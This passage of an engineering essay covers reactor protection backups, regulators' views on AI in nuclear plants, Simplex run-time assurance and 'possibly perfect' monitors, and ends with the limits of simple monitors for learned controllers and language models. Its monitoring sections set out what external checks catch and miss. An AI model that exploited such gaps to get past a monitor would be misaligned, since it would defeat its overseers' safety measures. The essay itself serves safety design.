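Neither HSE's letter nor the joint statement includes a cost estimate for the changes, but World Nuclear News reported that reworking the systems was harder in Finland and France, where construction was well advanced, whereas Britain and the United States required all studies to be complete before construction began.

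Work on Olkiluoto 3 began in 2005, and the plant was due to produce power in 2009. Regular production started only in April 2023, and the plant cost far more than its original price of about €3 billion. World Nuclear News' *Long hard road to new build* describes a dispute over the plant's control systems much like the one in Britain. But the plant was already about three years late when STUK raised its queries, and problems with concrete, welding and the contract also caused delays. The Finnish design included a hardware backup by April 2009, so the later British decision to add one cannot explain the Finnish plant's cost.

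In Britain, EDF and Areva submitted 24 documents about the backup alone, and ONR replied with 13 sets of questions. ONR also asked for an early schedule so that the 50,000 tests would not delay the start of operation. This work adds time and expense, but little compared with building a reactor, and engineers can make design changes much more cheaply on paper than in a half-finished plant.

### The case for relying on computers

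Digital systems can find many of their own faults. The EPR's Safety Automation System tests itself at startup and repeatedly while running, compares duplicate units with each other, and switches to a standby if the active one fails. A conventional backup may be idle for years, so its defects, like those of protective relays, may appear only when something else goes wrong. The EPR's backup partly avoids this problem because a steady clock signal in its circuits is meant to reveal failures during normal operation, but staff still have to test it periodically.

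Computers can also do calculations that are hard to do with a simple circuit. The Protection System calculates how close the coolant is to forming a layer of steam that would stop it cooling the fuel properly, and trips the reactor if the margin is too small. A simpler system may need wider safety margins, which would limit the reactor's output or cause more trips.

A second objection is that the backup may act when it should not. Every trip disturbs the plant and places a demand on other safety equipment. An extra system also adds another source of commands, so the plant needs a device that gives one command priority when two conflict. ONR considered that device very important to safety. A fault in it could block a correct command from a working system, which supports Perrow's warning about safeguards.

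Strict rules can also keep old equipment in service, because if every replacement needs years of analysis, an operator may prefer an ageing system with familiar faults. The British, US and Canadian regulators have acknowledged that the industry was slow to move from analogue to digital controls. New equipment can also age during a long review. The version of SPPA-T2000 in the original British design was becoming obsolete before construction started, and EDF and Areva had to assess a newer one.

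These objections are good reasons to use digital systems for the main protection, as the British EPR does, but they don't show that a second digital system is an adequate backup. A self-test finds a broken component more readily than a mistake in the requirements, and it may contain the shared fault. A simple backup seems worth the extra equipment for a function as limited as stopping and cooling a reactor, provided its engineers keep false trips rare. The EPR review can't show how often either design would fail, because it compared plans, not operating records.

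### Whether AI could have a safety function

The same reasoning now makes it very difficult to use AI to protect a reactor. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), advises designers to use the simplest suitable technology and says that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. The paper is not formal guidance, and each country still makes its own decisions.

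The three regulators judge an AI system by how independently it acts and how much harm its failure could do. Their most demanding category covers systems whose failure would have serious consequences and whose output a person has too little time to check. They give AI-optimised control and protection as a possible example. They do not rule out this use, but they require either that the AI works properly or that sturdier equipment limits the damage when it fails.

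The first option is currently not possible for most purposes, because the regulators know of no method for calculating an AI component's probability of failure. The EPR's safety case needed such a figure for every system. Without one, a designer could not justify even the 1 in 10 failure probability that Britain allows for Class 3 software. The regulators also think that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance, and that test results can quickly become obsolete if the AI keeps learning.

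AI that has no safety function can still affect safety. The regulators imagine a system that analyses maintenance records and recommends less work on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip may also trip the reactor, and the protection systems have to act more often. Reviewers who looked only at the AI's direct connections would miss this. The regulators also warn that people may stop monitoring an AI system that usually works, as the volunteers in Parasuraman's experiments did.

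They are more positive about uses where failure is tolerable. For example, an AI-controlled machine could handle radioactive material inside a sealed box so that workers receive less radiation, which might justify the small risk of damaging the box.

Regulators have since moved from general principles to trial cases. The NRC held a workshop in September 2024 to prepare for reviewing future AI applications (NRC, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*). *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international exercise in which participants worked through a hypothetical proposal to monitor a plant with AI in real time. In March 2026, ONR (2026) published a route map that, like the 2024 paper, ranks the risk of AI by its autonomy and the consequences of failure.

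Two months later, ONR (2026) reported on a seven-month project in which regulators and companies examined how to provide assurance for AI before deployment. The project concentrated on interpreting images and classifying data, tasks that are much easier to separate from a reactor's protection than the decision to trip the reactor. For AI closer to the controls, the 2024 paper suggests using conventional equipment to restrict what the AI can receive and do. If every output the equipment allows is safe, regulators can rely on the equipment and do not need to predict what the AI will choose.

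## Simple monitors over complex controllers

Conventional equipment can restrict an AI component only if a simple device can supervise a complex one. Two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, are narrower than their one-line summaries, which seem to rule out such supervision.

### What Ashby's law demands of a monitor

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, published the law of requisite variety in 1956. Variety is the number of different states something can be in. Picture a table with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response the regulator can make, and an outcome in every cell. The law assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice, so one response to two different disturbances always gives two different results. Then, however cleverly the regulator chooses,

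number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the regulator must use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances, which leaves at least 4 outcomes. Holding the outcome at a single value would need 12 responses. This is the source of the idea that a controller must be as varied as what it controls.

A monitor that only has to prevent one kind of harm has an easier job. To prevent a tank from overflowing, for example, it only has to keep the level below the rim, not at one value. Shutting off the inflow also breaks the law's assumption, because a closed inlet valve stops the water whatever the controller does, and so has the same result for a great many disturbances.

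The law of requisite variety still applies where different disturbances need different responses. If water can also flow back into the tank through the drain pipe, closing the inlet won't stop it, and the monitor needs a second response. The monitor needs a response for each different route to the harm, but there may be far fewer of these routes than things the controller can do.

The other result is a theorem that Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970, usually quoted as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They called a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. They proved that the simplest optimal regulators always respond in the same way to the same state of the system. "Model" means only this fixed mapping from states to responses. The mapping can assign thousands of states to one response and so discard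 nearly all information about the system. A float switch that closes a valve above a certain level is a model of the tank in this sense, although it distinguishes only two states.

Predictability also doesn't guarantee safety, since a tank that overflows every day is perfectly predictable. The theorem therefore doesn't show how detailed a safety monitor's model has to be.

Engineers often need little detail about a system to tell whether it is safe. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the term "viability domain" for the range of conditions in which a system stays safe. A few external measurements can show whether the system is inside that range. For example, a reactor's protection system relies on measurements of flows, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without tracking the details of what happens in the core.

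A monitor can be much simpler than the system it oversees if the harm is narrow, a few measurements reveal it in time, and some response works in every state where the monitor may have to act. Checking these conditions can take difficult analysis, but engineers can do most of it before the system starts running.

### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, turned this idea into a general design called Simplex, which he described in 2001. It is a form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and switches to a safe backup when needed. Foo's summary, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes the main parts:

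1. A complex controller runs the equipment in normal conditions. It can include parts that are hard to verify, such as neural networks.
2. A simple controller, built with well-understood methods, stands ready to take over. It gives up performance for stability, and engineers can check it with formal proofs.
3. A set of operating limits, such as a maximum engine speed, defines which states are acceptable.
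4. Within those limits lies the recovery region. From any state in it, the simple controller can take over, stay within the limits and bring the equipment back to its target.
5. Switching logic gives control to the simple controller before the equipment leaves the recovery region.

Foo points out that switching at the operating limits would be too late, just as a driver can't avoid a wall by braking at the last moment. To find the recovery region, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and keeps falling while the simple controller is in charge. If the equipment starts in a region where this quantity is below a certain value, it stays in that region. Engineers then look for the largest such region that fits within the operating limits. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use a related kind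 of proof for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode.

Sha points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the switching logic can safely allow a command without judging its quality, as long as the equipment will still be within its stability margin afterwards. He compares this to sorting a list with a fast, unverified program. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not change them, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program may need 499,500.

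The unverified part can be a person. After major surgery, some patients can press a button to get more morphine from a pump that could deliver a lethal dose. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, so the pump has to be safe no matter how often the patient presses the button.

Sha lists three conditions that engineers must prove: faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite all the faults the design allows for. The first condition is easy to violate by accident, as AWS's engineers found when they lost many of their repair tools in October 2025. Sha's group proposed putting the simple controller on its own chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it.

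### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose, with invented figures, that a learned controller sets the inflow to a water tank 500 cm deep. At full flow the level rises by 2 cm a second. The monitor reads the level once a second and can close the inlet valve, which takes 10 seconds. It has to act early enough to allow for every delay, assuming the worst each time:

| Source of delay or error | Time | Margin needed |
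|---|---|---|
| The level passes the threshold just after a reading | 1 s | 2 cm |
| The monitor processes the reading and sends the command | 1 s | 2 cm |
| The valve closes, with full flow until the end | 10 s | 20 cm |
| The sensor reads too low | | 5 cm |
| Total | 12 s | 29 cm |

The monitor must therefore close the valve when the reading reaches 471 cm. This rule holds for any controller, including one that fills the tank as fast as possible. The monitor needs one measurement and a few facts about the tank, and it would work just as well if the company replaced the AI model every month.

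This design leaves the top 29 cm of the tank, about 6%, unused. A faster valve would make some of that space usable. In a full Simplex design, the simple controller would also lower the level to a target, such as 300 cm, before the monitor returned control to the complex controller. If the monitor returned control at 470 cm, the two controllers might keep taking over from each other, much as AWS's load balancers kept removing and restoring the same capacity.

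### One good version, three versions or a simple backup

Sha also asked how engineers with a fixed budget should spend it. He started from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last bugs are the hardest to find, and all budgets are finite. In his model, the probability that a program runs without failure for time t is

R = exp(−kCt/E),

where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. With k and t set to 1, this becomes exp(−C/E).

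For C = 1 and E = 10, a single version has a reliability of 0.905. If three teams share the effort, each version gets only 3.33 and has a reliability of 0.741. A majority vote among them is right with probability 3R² − 2R³, which is 0.833, so voting makes the program less reliable. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, adds a backup with a tenth of the complexity. If the main program and the backup each get half of the effort, the model gives these results:

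| How the engineers spend an effort of 10 | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One version | 0.905 |
| Three versions and a majority vote | 0.833 |
| Two full versions and a perfect check that chooses between them | 0.967 |
| One full version, one simple backup and a perfect check | 0.996 |

The simple backup does best because a small program takes little effort to make reliable. But reduced service counts as a success in the last row, so that row is not quite comparable with the others.

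The model assumes that versions fail independently and that the check is perfect. Sha made both assumptions to be fair to the older methods, and acknowledged that they are hard to meet in practice. If the check catches only 90% of the main program's failures, the reliability in the last row falls to 0.979, and the system fails about six times as often.

Whether voting improves reliability also depends on the effort available. With an effort of 100, one version has a reliability of 0.990 and three voting versions 0.997. Voting is more reliable only above an effort of about 22. According to Foo's summary, a single version does better "nearly all the time", but the exceptions are programs that have had a lot of effort, as one would hope is true of those in critical infrastructure. Mistakes shared between versions would reduce the advantage of voting there.

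Evidence from real programs supports diversity more than Sha's first comparison does. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, report that in the known experiments, software with diverse versions was on average more reliable than a single version. Airbus has also used diverse software in its flight controls for many years. Sha's model is best read as a warning that diversity takes effort, because complexity and effort have no agreed units and nobody can use the formula to predict how often a particular program will fail.

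### A monitor that may be perfect

If two complex systems check each other, engineers need to know how often both fail on the same inputs, which is hard to measure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a sufficiently simple backup avoids this problem. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor pairs a program of about 100,000 lines with a much simpler hardwired system, and either one can shut the reactor down.

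Nobody could plausibly claim that the large program has no faults. The simple system might have none. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never have a critical failure however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the plant needs it, and pB the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Their argument runs as follows:

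1. Both systems have to fail for the plant to be unprotected.
2. A perfect backup never fails, so this can happen only if the backup is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect backup fails every time the complex system does.
4. Whether the backup is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this particular occasion.
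5. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied: the chance that the whole system fails is at most pA × pB.

The failure probabilities of two fallible systems can't simply be multiplied, because when one fails, the input is probably a hard one that the other is also more likely to fail on, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If pA, the probability that the main system fails, is 1 in 1,000, and pB, the probability that the backup is imperfect, is 1 in 100, then the probability that both fail is at most their product, 1 in 100,000. The engineers need only be 99% sure that the backup is perfect, which is more believable than a claim that its failure rate is extremely low.

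The bound depends on someone having defined the critical failures correctly, since a flawless program can enforce the wrong limit. The two systems should share almost nothing, and the bound leaves out hardware breakdowns. Testing has to resemble real operation, and can support values of pA down to about 1 in 10,000. If a test or proof reveals any fault in the backup, engineers can no longer claim it is perfect and have to replace it. Repairing it is not enough, because the fault shows that their methods let a fault through.

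Nobody knows pA and pB exactly. An engineer who sees the complex system fail may start to doubt that anyone understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the backup too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both systems, which makes the bound roughly C + pA × pB. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in the example to 2 in 100,000. If pA and pB were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. Better software would then hardly help until engineers had reduced the shared causes.

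A later method avoids C by multiplying the claimed limits on pA and pB and adding the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for pB, can be 85% confident that the whole system fails less than once in 100 million occasions. That leaves a 15% chance of being wrong, which is a lot for a reactor. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the original result to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", but an assessor's beliefs about the two systems can still depend on each other.

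### False trips need their own sum

The product pA × pB covers only missed detections. A backup that can shut down a plant can also do so when nothing is wrong, and the main system can't prevent it.

For a monitor that watches a controller in continuous operation, Littlewood and Rushby calculate the rate of dangerous failures separately from the rate of false trips, in which the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. The rate of dangerous failures is at most the controller's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting those failures. The rate of false trips is the probability that the monitor is capable of false trips, multiplied by how often it would then make them. Both calculations also need a term for parts that the controller and monitor share, such as sensors.

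Suppose the controller breaks a safety limit once in 1,000 hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a violation. Dangerous failures then happen at most once in a million hours on average. If the controller and monitor also share a sensor that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the average is at most 11 failures in a million hours, 10 of them caused by the sensor.

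Suppose also that the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes it trip falsely, and that a monitor with this fault would do so every 1,000 hours. The average is again one false trip per million hours. But a particular monitor either never trips falsely or does so about every six weeks, so an operator would soon find out which kind it was. That would be acceptable for a monitor that only warns a pilot but much less so for one that disconnects a power line, so Littlewood and Rushby ask for far stronger evidence when a false trip has serious consequences.

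### Experience in aircraft

Aviation has used simple monitors and backups for decades. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the 747's older control laws. Sha counts the older laws as simple because engineers had used them for more than 25 years and understood them well. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the second one can handle.

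Aviation guidelines also let designers concentrate their effort on the monitor. Software for the most critical functions must normally meet the strictest standard, Level A. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a designer can instead combine a Level C main system, two levels lower, with a Level A monitor.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014, is close to an ideal example of a simple monitor. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It works the same way whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, so it acts only at the last moment,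 which keeps false trips rare.

The X-62A, a modified F-16, has flown with learned controllers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in 2024 that AI had flown the aircraft in 21 test flights, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Engineers made more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software during the testing. Safety pilots could switch the AI off but didn't need to during the dogfights. The lack of interventions is encouraging about the AI, but it provides little evidence of how well a pilot would have taken over.

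Littlewood and Rushby describe two airliner incidents in which monitors went wrong. In one, in February 2005, engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier sent commands to the pumps. Both had faults, and the one in charge couldn't send anything. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of a false alarm.

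In May 1997, an Airbus A300 on American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. A monitor that checked for faulty data from the aircraft's electronics treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, but the aircraft was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

That monitor worked as specified, so proving its software perfect would not have helped. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all failures of modern aircraft to faulty requirements and none to software that failed to meet its requirements, with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as their main example. This record supports using simple, well-checked software, but it also suggests that the hardest part of building a monitor is deciding what it should watch for.

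### Sensors, worn parts and places with no safe state

The tank's monitor is useless if its sensor sticks at 300 cm. A second sensor of a different kind, such as a pressure gauge at the bottom, would help, but the monitor then needs a rule for when the two disagree. Software that cleans up sensor readings can also fail. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software used a poor method to filter spikes out of the airflow-angle data. The aircraft's diverse flight-control software could not compensate because the filtering had no diverse backup.

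Wear can also invalidate the calculation. If the inlet valve gets stiff and takes 30 seconds to close, the margin has to be 69 cm instead of 29 cm, and the old threshold would let the tank overflow. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical failures can change how equipment behaves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. They propose a version with a simple controller that tolerates such changes and a monitor that estimates how far the equipment has departed from its design. This version covers more failures but makes the trusted part more complicated.

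A larger problem is that many systems have no safe state. Suppose the tank supplies cooling water to a factory, and the factory's use lowers the level by 1 cm a second. Closing the inlet at 471 cm prevents an overflow but leaves the factory without water in less than eight minutes. The backup must keep the level between two limits, so it has to be a working controller rather than just a valve.

Power grids have this problem on a much larger scale. Disconnecting a plant may protect it but harm the rest of the grid, as happened in Spain in 2025. Littlewood and Rushby note that a monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so something else has to take over. An airliner usually carries a backup, but a grid has one only if operators keep enough spare capacity.

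When the backup has a difficult job, designers may want it to be a learned controller too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe, so a neural network could serve as the backup. On a driverless train, a checker could calculate whether the backup's planned stop would end before the next obstacle, and refuse any new command that left no such stop available. Safety would then depend on the checker and its model of the train's brakes instead of on the backup, and the checker would still be much simpler than either controller.

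### Harms that no simple rule describes

A monitor for a self-driving car has a harder job than one for a train on a fixed track. The car's monitor can easily enforce a speed limit, or keep the car within the conditions its makers designed it for. But it has to recognise pedestrians to prevent the car from hitting them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) acknowledge in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that such a monitor may itself need AI, which should differ from the AI it checks. The argument for a possibly perfect monitor then no longer applies, and mistakes that the monitor shares with the car's AI matter again.

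For language models, they think the difficulty is greater still. A general-purpose model can do almost any task that a person does at a computer, and for many of these tasks it is hard even to define a correct answer. How far a simple monitor can help depends on what the model's output is for:

| Output | What a simple monitor can check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed switching action on the grid | Whether any line would exceed its limit, using a power-flow calculation | An error in the grid model |
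| A command to delete a database | Whether the database is on a protected list | A live database that nobody put on the list |
| Advice to postpone maintenance | Whether a legal deadline would pass | A plausible but mistaken reading of the records |
| An explanation of an alarm | Whether the figures match the measurements | A wrong cause that fits the figures |

The first two outputs are actions whose effects someone can define beforehand. The others work by changing what a person believes, and the harm may come weeks later from a decision that looked reasonable at the time.

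Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should stop trying to train AI models to behave as intended ("alignment") and should instead build systems that use AI safely. They consider alignment intractable for opaque models and argue that training will always leave a huge number of defects, each of them rare. They want regulators to require external monitoring, separation between parts and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses.

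That is good advice for a controller with a narrow job, such as filling a tank or charging a battery. It is less complete for models that give advice, because an external monitor can block only the harms that somebody has described. Bloomfield and Rushby call internal improvements to models "welcome and necessary", though insufficient, and recommend research on AI checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than what they monitor. Until such checkers exist, a company could accept advice only on questions where staff can check the answer independently. It could also turn advice into a concrete proposal before anyone acts on it. For example, "run this pump for another 400 hours, and stop if vibration exceeds this limit" gives a monitor a number to watch, which "postpone the maintenance" does not.
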